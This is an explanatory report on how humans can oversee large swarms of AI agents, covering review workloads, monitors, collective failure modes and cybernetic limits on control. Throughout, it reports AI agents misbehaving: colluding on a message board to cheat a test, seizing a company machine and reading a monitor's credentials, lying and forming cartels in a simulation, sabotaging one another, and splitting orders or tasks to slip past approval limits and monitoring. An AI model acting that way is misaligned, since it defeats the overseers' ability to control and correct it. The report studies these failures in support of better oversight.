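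Fan-outs in experiments have often been small. *Plan or not* (2014) measured how much attention people gave a remote robot in a search-and-rescue task. The fan-out was 1.66 for a robot that couldn't plan and 2.30 for one that could, so each robot took up about 60% or 43% of a person's time, respectively. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study in which people directed simulated robots in a search. The benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, though the researchers suspected that this number depended heavily on the task. Memory is another limit. According to *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), a person can typically keep track of only about five to nine things at once.

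### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence that one person can direct a much larger group comes from OFFSET, a program of the US military research agency DARPA. Over six field exercises, teams sent swarms of small drones and wheeled robots into mock towns at army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the last exercise, in November 2021, and concludes that one person can.

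Their commander wore a virtual reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table, with an icon for each robot. The robots had to find and deal with printed tags that stood for enemies, bystanders, explosives and intelligence. The commander could launch a prepared plan or give an order such as "Surveil", which meant inspecting a building. A program called the dispatcher chose suitable robots nearby and translated the order into instructions for each. The robots planned their own routes and could swap places when a drone's battery ran low.

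The team estimated the strain on the two trained commanders by combining measurements of mental, physical, speech and hearing workload with modelled values for visual workload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were in the overload range. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said that the commander's workload crossed the threshold frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time". The commanders still completed their missions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the program that set out to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

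This is strong evidence against any fixed limit of eight or ten. But it comes from two experts using an interface built for the job. In Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, Adams herself called the work a first step, not "a final solution that shows everything is OK". A few minutes of overload may also matter a great deal if several robots are in trouble at the time.

### Why an order is cheaper than a check

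The commanders could manage a hundred robots because they mostly gave orders to groups. An order to a whole group takes the same time however many robots are in it, but checking robots one by one takes longer as the group grows. If each check takes 30 seconds, checking 100 robots takes 50 minutes and checking 1,000 takes more than eight hours.

Giving an order may take the same effort whatever the size of the group, but commanding a larger group is probably still harder on the operator. *From One to Many* (2024) found that operators became more emotionally aroused as the number of active robots increased and as the session went on.

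The OFFSET commanders also rarely needed to check individual robots, because a small icon showed each robot's battery level, connection and current task, and a voice announced when a task had failed. The designers knew in advance most of what could go wrong with a robot, and a robot with a flat battery is easy to tell from one that is working.

AI agents are harder to summarise this way, because an agent that completed its task by a forbidden route may look exactly like one that completed it honestly. A green icon would be misleading for both. The OFFSET result therefore supports the claim that one person can set a large swarm's goals, but it is much weaker evidence that one person can see what the agents are doing and correct them.

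### Reading what the agents write

A supervisor could follow the agents' messages instead of checking each agent. In July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read them all. At the same pace, a record of 175,000 messages would take about 1,458 hours, or 36 working weeks.

The messages in the July record arrived over about five days, so a team with five people reading at all times could just about have kept up. With eight-hour shifts, that means a staff of about 15, which a large AI company could afford. The Navier–Stokes run was much busier, with more than eight messages a second, and would have needed more than 250 people reading at all times.

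Thirty seconds is also too short to review a file of code, and the messages leave out most of what the agents did and all of their private reasoning.

A supervisor can read a random sample of messages instead of all of them. Suppose 1% of messages contain evidence of a problem. A sample of 300, which takes two and a half hours to read, has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the full record has 70,000 messages or 70 million. Sampling would probably have exposed the July attack quickly, since most of the agents on the board had joined in. Sampling works badly for rare events. If only one message in 10,000 contains evidence, the supervisor has to read about 30,000 messages, which takes 250 hours, to have the same chance of finding one.

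The reader must also recognise the problem when they see it. Agents that work together for days develop shorthand, such as the "lanes" and "permadeath" of July, and they refer to files and earlier decisions that a newcomer hasn't seen. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists communication that "drifts beyond human legibility" and oversight that becomes saturated before people can intervene among the ways such systems can fail.

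Hand-offs create a similar difficulty even when every message is in plain English. An agent typically passes on a summary of its work, and the next agent summarises that. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping an important warning, the warning has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten hand-offs. If it is lost, a supervisor who reads only the final report can't tell that it existed. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article about Australian Army operations with robots, makes the related point that nobody can use all the data from an operation, but leaving some out may mislead.

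### What happened when one company doubled its output

Software companies offer some of the best evidence on how people oversee AI at work because they keep a record of each review. A programmer proposes a change in a "pull request", and a colleague normally reviews it before anyone merges it into the product. If the change causes problems, someone can revert (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, AI had written about 90% of them.

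Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. If the human-reviewed share was also 89% in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

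The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

None of this produced an obvious disaster. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results could mean that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers did it well enough.

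The data fit that conclusion but don't establish it. A steady merge rate means little when the people who decide what to merge have become less strict. Reverts record only changes that somebody found fault with and chose to undo, so they miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues say they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out some loss. They also studied developers using coding tools, so their results don't show how well a person would supervise a thousand agents that talk to one another.

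*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a formal human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects active throughout the period, the share fell only to about 40%, so part of the drop came from changes in which projects were counted. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code, even on code that showed no trace of AI use.

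*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), the pull requests of four out of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those written by people. Both findings could be true, since a few long discussions can raise the average while most changes get no comment. He and colleagues also found slightly more human comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones by the same author. So reviewers still pay attention to what AI writes, but they have far more of it to review.

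### Why people stop looking closely

Even a supervisor with enough time may not use it well, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. If one request in 500 is harmful, someone who approves every request without reading it is right 99.8% of the time, and each harmless approval makes the next one easier. By that reasoning, Timothy B. Lee's decision to give Claude Code blanket permissions was fairly sensible.

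Supervisors can also lose vigilance, because people who watch for rare events get worse at spotting them over time, even when they are trying. A supervisor who has read 400 dull reports may read the 401st without taking it in.

These weaknesses undo some of the benefit of better agents. A more reliable agent can work alone for longer, which raises the fan-out, but it also gives the supervisor less practice at noticing failures and less reason to expect them. If the owner responds to a good record by assigning more agents to each person, the work becomes even more monotonous.

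Robotics researchers describe a related "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators do badly because they are no longer engaged in the task or aware of its state. An operator may be able to step in but need ten minutes to work out what is happening. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* reports a partial remedy from earlier work by the same researchers, who found that people performed better when they could control both the goal of the whole task and individual robots. For a swarm of AI agents, that would mean letting supervisors take over some of the work occasionally, which would keep them in practice but take more of their attention.

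### The slow chief executive

Supervisors may also be too slow. Anthony Aguirre makes this point in "Control Inversion", an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive spends one working day on a decision, the staff do ten weeks' work. In the newsletter Import AI's retelling, the staff start to work around their boss.

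In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) writes about superintelligent systems, which he expects could run hundreds of times faster than people. The July agents were far less capable, but people responding to them already had some of the same trouble keeping up. On July 19, the agents took control of one of OpenAI's own machines before anyone began to stop the runs.

But speed alone doesn't remove a chief executive's power. If the bank won't release money without the chief executive's signature, the staff have to wait for it, however fast they think. Owners can also make agents wait for approval before they spend money, delete data or contact outsiders. Aguirre's analogy is most worrying when the staff have both a reason and a way to avoid the signature, as the July agents did.

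A company that waits for human approval can also fall behind competitors that don't. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman says that companies run by AI might operate much faster than those run by people. He adds that AI workers would be easier to manage because they don't need the same motivation and pay. That may be true of hiring and payroll, but a person would still need just as long to understand a decision.

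### Is ten agents the limit?

Davenport, who writes about managing AI at work, puts the limit at about ten agents per person. People who run coding agents report roughly similar numbers. VirtusLab's *Span of control = how many agents you can effectively supervise* reports that the software engineer Addy Osmani runs five to ten in parallel and tops out at around five. *How Many Can You Manage* estimates that a person who checks all the output by hand can manage two or three, and that good automatic tests could raise this to ten or more.

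These figures are personal estimates rather than experimental results, but the fan-out formula explains why they cluster where they do. For one person to supervise ten agents, each agent must be safe to leave alone for nine times as long as a check takes. If properly reviewing a piece of code takes 15 minutes, each agent must be safe alone for two and a quarter hours. Many coding tasks can run that long without much danger if the agent stays inside a sandbox. An agent that moves money or changes a live website may not be safe alone for five minutes.

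Ten agents per person is a reasonable rule of thumb for close supervision of moderately risky work, but the number varies with the work. One trained commander could manage a hundred robots with simple tasks and clear signals, while a single difficult robot took up more than half of someone's attention. A better rule would require a company to state how long its agents can safely run alone and how long a proper check takes, and to show how it measured both. The limit would be calculated from those figures.

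One advantage of a fixed limit is that an inspector can enforce it by counting. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the human oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act are poorly suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. A limit of ten agents per person would be clearer than a vague duty to oversee, but extremely demanding for a large swarm. A company with 10,000 agents would need 1,000 supervisors at any moment, and perhaps three times as many if the agents ran day and night.

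Even then, each supervisor would see only ten agents. If the problem came from what thousands of agents were doing together, every supervisor might report that their own ten looked fine. Someone would still have to combine the reports, and that person could also handle only a limited number.

### Supervising by exception

The usual reply is that software should watch the swarm and people should check only the exceptions. Factories and power stations work this way, and the more ambitious estimates for coding agents assume that automatic tests will approve routine work. In the fan-out formula, a good monitor can greatly raise the limit because a person can safely leave each agent alone for longer.

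How much a monitor helps depends on the number of false alarms. For example, 10,000 agents that each take 100 actions a day take a million in total. If ten of those actions are seriously harmful, a monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Checking these at two minutes each would take about 33 hours. Fewer than 1% of all the alarms would be real, so the people checking them would also be tempted to approve everything without looking closely.

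The company could make the monitor less sensitive, though it would then miss more real trouble, or use another AI model to sort the alarms. Rules and tests catch only what their designers anticipated, so AI monitors are attractive for judging unfamiliar behaviour. They can also read millions of messages.

But somebody has to check the monitors. Osmani's rule is that a separate verifier, never the agent itself, should approve an agent's work. A verifier that runs on the same model as the agent is only weakly separate, and the AI readers that Wijk and colleagues used often adopted the agents' point of view. A monitor may also become a target, as OpenAI's did when agents read its credentials.

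People can test a monitor with planted errors, as they can test human reviewers. A company might stage 100 known violations among the ordinary traffic each week, without telling the staff on duty, and count how many the monitor flags and how many the staff then act on. A few people can run this test however large the swarm is. Rechecking every decision the monitor makes would bring back the workload it was meant to remove, and a second monitor would itself need checking. The test covers only the kinds of trouble that somebody thought to stage, so a good score would be weak evidence that the monitor can catch a new kind of attack.

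Tracking how staff respond to alarms is as important as counting the alarms. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm in late June, but staff let the run continue, and a better detector would not have changed that decision. Automatically pausing the flagged agent might have changed it, with little lost work. If each of the 1,000 false alarms in the example stopped one agent for an hour, the swarm would lose about 0.4% of its working time. Pausing the whole group at every alarm would bring the work to a standstill, so someone would still have to judge when the trouble had spread beyond one agent.

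## How well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group

Checking agents one at a time, whether a person or a monitor does it, protects a swarm only if safe agents form a safe group. Developers assume this when they test a model by itself and then run a thousand copies of it together.

Some properties of individual agents carry over to the group. If no agent costs more than a dollar an hour, a thousand agents cost at most a thousand dollars an hour. But not all properties do. Suppose two agents each know a different half of a vault's ten-digit code. Neither can open the vault alone, but together they can. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns companies that a collection of safe agents may not be a safe collection.

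Whether we can infer that a group is safe because its agents are safe depends a lot on what "safe" means. Developers usually mean that an agent behaved well in tests, mostly on its own. The inference would be much stronger if "safe" meant that an agent behaves well whatever other agents send it, but nobody can test an agent against everything a thousand others might write. Even if every agent met that standard, the group could still cause harm with each agent doing its job.

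### Harm that no agent intends

Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a retailer with three agents. The first notices a viral trend and predicts that demand for retro game consoles will rise by 300%. The second orders a huge stock, assuming that prices will stay the same. The third sees the same forecast and raises prices by 250%. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. Testing each agent separately would have found nothing wrong, because the loss came from the combination of two reasonable decisions.

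The same structure can hide an attack. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for a cyber espionage campaign. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains that the hackers had the work split into harmless-looking pieces and given to separate Claude agents. The agents carried out the pieces, and Anthropic's monitoring missed what the pieces added up to. The hackers intended the harm, but the agents could not see it in their own parts of the work. Anderson also cites a study by Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring each agent's record separately fails against this kind of attack, so a monitor has to look at the records together.

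In *AI: the swarm is here*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, points out that other fields are familiar with well-behaved individuals forming a badly behaved group. Baronchelli's examples are banks that look sound individually but can bring down the financial system through their connections, and drivers who each follow sensible rules but together create waves of traffic.

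### Errors that spread

In another of Reid and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent reorganises the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states. Each later agent makes a competent decision based on a number it has no reason to doubt. A human colleague might have asked whether demand had really grown tenfold, but Reid and colleagues say language-model agents typically accept what they receive. They wrote that in 2025, and newer models may be more sceptical.

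*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measures this kind of spread by planting a known error in the first agent's instructions and counting the share of agents that have adopted it after each step. When the agents work in a chain, the error spreads one agent at a time. In a more connected group, an agent may receive the error from several others, and the repetition makes the agent more likely to adopt it. If each neighbour that repeats the error has a 20% chance of convincing an agent, five neighbours have a 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, chance. Yet all five may have got the error from the same source, in which case the repetitions after the first add no evidence.

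The spread of an error among agents has a threshold, as the spread of an infectious disease does. In the simplest model, each agent that adopts an error passes it on to R others on average. If R is below 1, the error dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) agents, which is two agents when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the error can reach much of the group. An owner who adds channels between agents a few at a time might therefore notice no difference for a long time, then see errors spread much further once R passes 1.

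### Copies that fail together

Many agents can also make the same error at once without passing it to one another. Reid and colleagues imagine a bank's fraud detection system with five specialised agents, all adapted from the same model. Fraudsters find a way to word transactions that the model consistently misjudges, so all five agents miss the fraud. The system then reports high confidence because its agents agree. Gradient Institute's *Your First Gradient Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the organisation where Reid works, says that agreement among agents reviewing the same task "feels like reliability".

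Anderson worries about a more dangerous version. Many of an AI company's agents may work in the same code base or read the same popular website, and if something there causes a model to misbehave, it could affect every copy that encounters it. This could happen without the agents having a plan or a secret goal, so tests showing that a model has no secret goal would not rule it out.

### One breach in a thousand

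Suppose a swarm has 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of committing a serious breach on any given day. A developer who tested one of these agents for 100 days would have a 90% chance of seeing no breach.

If each of 1,000 agents has a 99.9% chance of behaving well on a given day, and the agents fail independently, the chance that all of them behave well that day is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At least one agent would therefore misbehave on about 63% of days.

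Now suppose the agents are copies that always fail together. Nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 1,000 agents commit a breach. The average is still one breach per agent per 1,000 days, but the staff no longer get the regular practice at handling single breaches that independent failures would give them. The swarm also has about a 69% chance of running for a whole year without incident, which could easily persuade its owner that it was safe.

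The worst case is when agents fail independently but share what they find, so that one agent's breach lets in all the others. Then all 1,000 agents get in on 63% of days. Breaches are as frequent as in the first case and as large as in the second, and the average number of agents that get in rises from one a day to more than 600. Real swarms will usually be less extreme, because some agents won't join in and someone may fix the security hole first. But the July attack came close to the worst case, since most of the agents established on the message board joined in once one had succeeded.

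Making each agent safer helps, but the required improvement is large. To keep the daily chance of any breach among 1,000 independent agents below 1%, a developer would need to reduce each agent's daily chance of a breach to about one in 100,000, making it 100 times safer than before. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 days of agent testing without a single breach. Testing all 1,000 agents at once would take 300 days, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

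### When breaking the rule pays

A group can also get worse over time because bad behaviour is rewarded. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that are told by radio to abort their trip because there are whales nearby. Ninety turn back and catch nothing, while ten keep going and return with a catch. Fewer boats may turn back the next time, since those that ignored the warning did better.

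If a tenth of the remaining law-abiding captains gave up obeying the rules after each trip, the rule-breakers would be in the majority after six trips. No captain would have to persuade another, because the rule-breakers' larger catches would be reason enough to switch. Something similar could happen in an open population of agents. If a purchasing agent that never misleads suppliers pays higher prices than one that does, its owner may switch to the less honest agent, even without knowing why it gets better deals.

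The story shows that a mostly safe group may not stay that way. It doesn't show that safe agents can form an unsafe group, because ten captains ignored the warning from the start. The outcome also depends on the rewards, which people can change. If a forbidden catch is worth $1,000 and the authorities find one offender in five, a fine of more than $5,000 makes turning back the better choice. Bariach and Law worry that agents will meet in places where no authority can impose such a fine. They still think that safer agents generally make for a safer environment, but they want people to invest just as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact.

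Training can select for bad behaviour in much the same way. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training together with some business-specific training. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Claude Opus 4.8. So a developer can sometimes undo this kind of selection if it tests agents against one another and notices the problem.

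### A bias that appears only in the group

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a harmless case in which a group developed a preference that its members did not seem to have. Each group had 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each round, two agents paired at random each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a larger group.

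All the groups settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds, and even groups of 200 reached agreement. Nobody had told the agents to agree as a group, and they earned points only for agreeing in pairs.

The researchers then reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round, which is statistically no different from a coin toss. By the third round they chose it 56.3% of the time, and groups came to favour M. The cause was a difference in how agents reacted to failure. Agents that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Each time an agent chose M, its partners became slightly more likely to choose M later.

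Each agent had this lopsided reaction, so the bias did not belong only to the group. Ashery and colleagues found the reaction by giving agents particular histories and recording what they chose next. A developer could therefore find such a bias by testing single agents, but only by knowing which histories to try. With ten letters and a memory of five rounds, there are ten billion possible histories, and running the group is a much easier way to discover which ones matter.

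In a last set of experiments, the researchers took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added committed agents that always chose the other one. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 of 24, a majority), depending on the model and the letter. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. The comparison between models is rough, because the group with the lowest threshold was larger and had a shorter memory. More consistently, it took a larger share of committed agents to overturn a letter the group favoured. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter with no committed agents present.

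This suggests that establishing a good convention at the start may not keep a swarm honest, because the convention may not last if the agents lean towards something else. But choosing a letter has no consequences outside the game, and all four models are now old. Critics have also argued that such results look the same as data leakage, in which a model repeats what it saw in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the research but accepts that more work is needed. For an owner, the dispute matters mainly for predicting how the group will behave. A group that has memorised how to coordinate can be just as hard to redirect as one that worked it out, but it may behave differently in situations missing from its training data.

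### Which teams make errors worse

The second experiment measured how teams of agents perform on more practical work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The best models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No team had more than four agents, and each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with.

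In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that assigned and reviewed work. Decentralised teams debated until they agreed, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents. The last three columns of the table show how each structure's success rate differed from a single agent's.

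| Team structure | Error factor | Financial analysis | Software repair | Game planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | +57% | −15% | −70% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | +81% | −3% | −50% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | +75% | −5% | −42% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | +73% | −2% | −39% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the error factors from the records of the agents' work, as a measure of the extra effort that coordination failures caused. The factor of 17.2 for independent teams does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. Independent teams, for example, succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average, compared with 46.6% for single agents.

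A simple bound confirms that the factor of 17 can't be a ratio of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents working on separate parts of a job, each with the same chance of an error, where one uncaught error spoils the result. The team's chance of failure is then at most n times that of a single agent, so the factor for a team of four could not exceed four.

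Central review seemed to help in most cases, but not all. On a set of command-line tasks, centralised teams did 19% worse than single agents, while independent teams did 2% better. Planning got worse under every team structure because each step depended on the one before, and dividing up the steps added work without saving any. Kim and colleagues also found that the error factor did not significantly predict performance once they took other features of the teams into account. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a reviewer can contain mistakes in a small team, but it provides little evidence about groups of a thousand agents and none about agents that break rules on purpose.

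### Two lists of what can go wrong

Researchers have begun to classify how groups of agents fail. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The retailer's unsold consoles are an example of miscoordination, and the July attack of collusion. Anderson describes an example of conflict from an experiment in which Anthropic told agents to convert the same code into different programming languages. The agents tried to stop one another, sometimes by sabotage.

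The Gradient Institute's list, from Reid and colleagues, has six failure types and assumes that one organisation runs all the agents:

- One agent's mistake causes further mistakes down the line.
- Agents misunderstand or lose information in messages, for instance when an engineering agent calls a substation "stable" and a publicity agent announces that the power is back.
- Agents built on the same model share its blind spots.
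- Agents agree with one another too readily, so a doubtful claim turns into a confident consensus.
- Agents misjudge what the others know or are about to do.
- Agents with different targets work against one another or against the organisation.

In an example of the last type, an inventory agent must keep shelves full while a finance agent must save cash. When the finance agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Reid and colleagues consider an orchestrated system less exposed to the last three failures than a group of department agents that each run their own affairs. Their newer report for the Australian government extends the analysis to agents from different organisations.

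Most of the Gradient Institute's list concerns unreliable agents, while the foundation's list gives more weight to agents' goals. Unreliability was probably the more pressing problem for most companies in 2025. The July attack fits the foundation's list better, because the problem there was how well the agents cooperated.

Two of the four lessons Anderson draws from the recent incidents are that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups, and that copies can go wrong together. He supports the first with a study by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model acting alone. He also points to agents from a second developer, Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that instances of the company's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

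Anderson's third lesson is that rogue swarms will tend to have ambitious goals. Agents can often reach modest goals alone, but they need help with ambitious ones and so have more reason to recruit others. Also, if operators keep shutting swarms down, the most persistent ones are the most likely to survive. This is plausible, but Anderson admits the July evidence is mixed. Those agents looked for help because they were stuck, but they kept to the narrow aim of passing their test.

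The fourth lesson is a dilemma about training. Agents trained to cooperate may abandon their own task for one the group assigns, and OpenAI believes such training contributed to the July attack. But agents trained to ignore the group may hold to their goals so firmly that their owners also struggle to correct them. Anderson cautions that the group may not have changed its members much in July. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so its peers may have given it an excuse more than a motive.

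### When a group corrects its members

Groups can also be better than their members. If five agents each answer a question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is correct about 94% of the time. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which five agents together scored 89% on a standard set of short programming problems, where voting cancels out individual mistakes. If the five agents always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and the owner pays for four extra agents without gaining any accuracy.

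A central reviewer can have a similar effect on breaches. In the example of 1,000 independent agents, a reviewer that stopped 90% of breaches before they did any harm would reduce the daily chance of a successful breach from 63% to about 10%. Stopping 99% would reduce it to about 1%, and this is far easier to arrange than making every agent 100 times safer. But these reductions depend on the reviewer seeing each action in time and not sharing the agents' flaws. The reviewer also becomes a single point of failure, because an orchestrator that misunderstands the job passes its mistake to every agent below it.

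Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. But he adds that researchers may find it hard to simulate the kinds of ideas that would spread in a real swarm.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which compares that year's incidents with the behaviour of human crowds in a crisis, argues that a group's ability to correct errors depends partly on whether its agents can check one another's claims. An agent can run code to see if it works, or pass a proof to software that examines every step, but it has no comparable way to check a forecast of next year's demand. Amplification is therefore most likely where claims are hard to check, the agents share a model, and each acts on a message before anyone has reviewed it.

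Checking facts doesn't help with an agent that knows the rule and breaks it anyway. *The Crowd in the Machine* also makes this distinction. Suppose 101 agents decide by majority vote whether to do something forbidden. If each independently has a 40% chance of voting for it, the group approves it only about 2% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the group approves it about 98% of the time. Voting therefore restrains a mostly honest group but makes a mostly dishonest one more reliably dishonest. In July, most of the agents on the message board already wanted a way around the rules.

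## What mathematical results say about controlling many agents

Experiments on groups of agents cover only the models and group sizes that researchers tried. A theorem could cover more, because it holds for every system that meets its assumptions. Three kinds of mathematical results are relevant to swarms. Results from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, set limits on what a controller with few possible responses can achieve. Control theory provides an exact test of whether signals can steer a system to any state. Computability theory shows that no program can predict what every other program will do. The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is over whether real swarms meet the assumptions.

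### Ashby's law and ten decisions

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained his law of requisite variety with a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
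| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator who wants outcome "a" can always get it by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, the regulator can't get "a" in row 3, and the three rows will produce at least two different outcomes.

The general proof is short. Suppose that no column contains the same outcome twice. To keep getting one outcome, the regulator must switch to a new column in every row. When the columns run out, the next row forces a second outcome. With r disturbances and c responses, the number of different outcomes therefore can't fall below r/c. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

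variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the variety of one yes-or-no choice.

Suppose each of 1,200 agents, about the number on the July message board, can be in one of four states: working, stuck, waiting or breaking a rule. Each agent has two bits of variety, so the group has 2,400. A supervisor who makes ten yes-or-no decisions supplies 10 bits. On Ashby's assumptions, at least 2,390 bits of variety remain in the outcome, so the supervisor has hardly any control over the details.

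An exercise in Ashby's book describes a general in a similar position. He faces ten enemy divisions, and the manoeuvres of each have a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers can bring him 576,000 bits of intelligence a day, and he can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. The intelligence amounts to less than 6% of the enemy's total variety of 10 million bits, and the orders to less than 4%.

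### Cutting the variety down

The figure of 2,390 bits applies only if every difference between the agents matters, and most owners care about far fewer. If the owner only wants no agent to break a rule, any combination of the other three states is acceptable. There are 3^1200 such combinations, equivalent to about 1,902 bits, so the supervisor has to supply about 498 bits instead of 2,400, which is still far more than ten decisions can provide.

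Some protections also remove variety without anyone choosing a response. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, calls this buffering and subtracts it as a further term in the inequality. Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell, which makes many kinds of blow equally harmless. A sandbox that works is a buffer, because none of the many things agents can do inside it affects anything outside.

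Ashby thought that people blame size for difficulties that come from variety. If disturbances occur only in certain combinations, the controller faces fewer of them than it seems, and discovering such a constraint may turn "regulation impossible" into "regulation possible". Suppose the 1,200 agents fall into five groups, and all the agents in a group are always in the same state. The swarm then has only 10 bits of variety, which ten decisions can match. An owner can also impose a constraint, such as by letting only five agents work at a time and holding the rest at a standstill.

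That would be a drastic remedy, since a company that pays for 1,200 agents presumably wants most of them to work. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety and alignment, in which rules that keep subordinates aligned also make them less able to handle surprises.

A better option is to build a machine to do the regulating. Suppose each agent has four states, and there are four possible responses to each state. Choosing a response for every state takes 8 bits, and software can then apply those choices to all 1,200 agents as often as necessary. Ashby makes the same point with a heated water bath that is subject to three kinds of disturbance. A series of 400 disturbances can occur in 3^400 different orders, but a machine with three rules can handle all of them. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, cites a similar division of labour, with machines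 handling the variety and people setting the boundaries.

So ten decisions can be enough if one rule suits every agent and the software can tell which state each agent is in. The second condition is hard to meet because an agent that is breaking a rule may look as if it is working. The rule also treats agents one at a time. If harm depends on what two agents do together, as with the two halves of a vault code, the software has to consider 719,400 pairs of agents.

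Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety (what it can do) from its effective variety (what it will do). Only effective variety counts towards Ashby's requirement. In late June, for example, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run that had set off an alarm, but they let it continue.

Some regulators also respond to a disturbance only after it has done some damage. A thermostat responds to a cold flask placed in a water bath only when the water cools. As *An Introduction to Cybernetics* explains, such a regulator can't be perfect, because it gets its information from its own errors. A company that finds out about breaches only from incidents has the same limitation, which is tolerable as long as the incidents are small.

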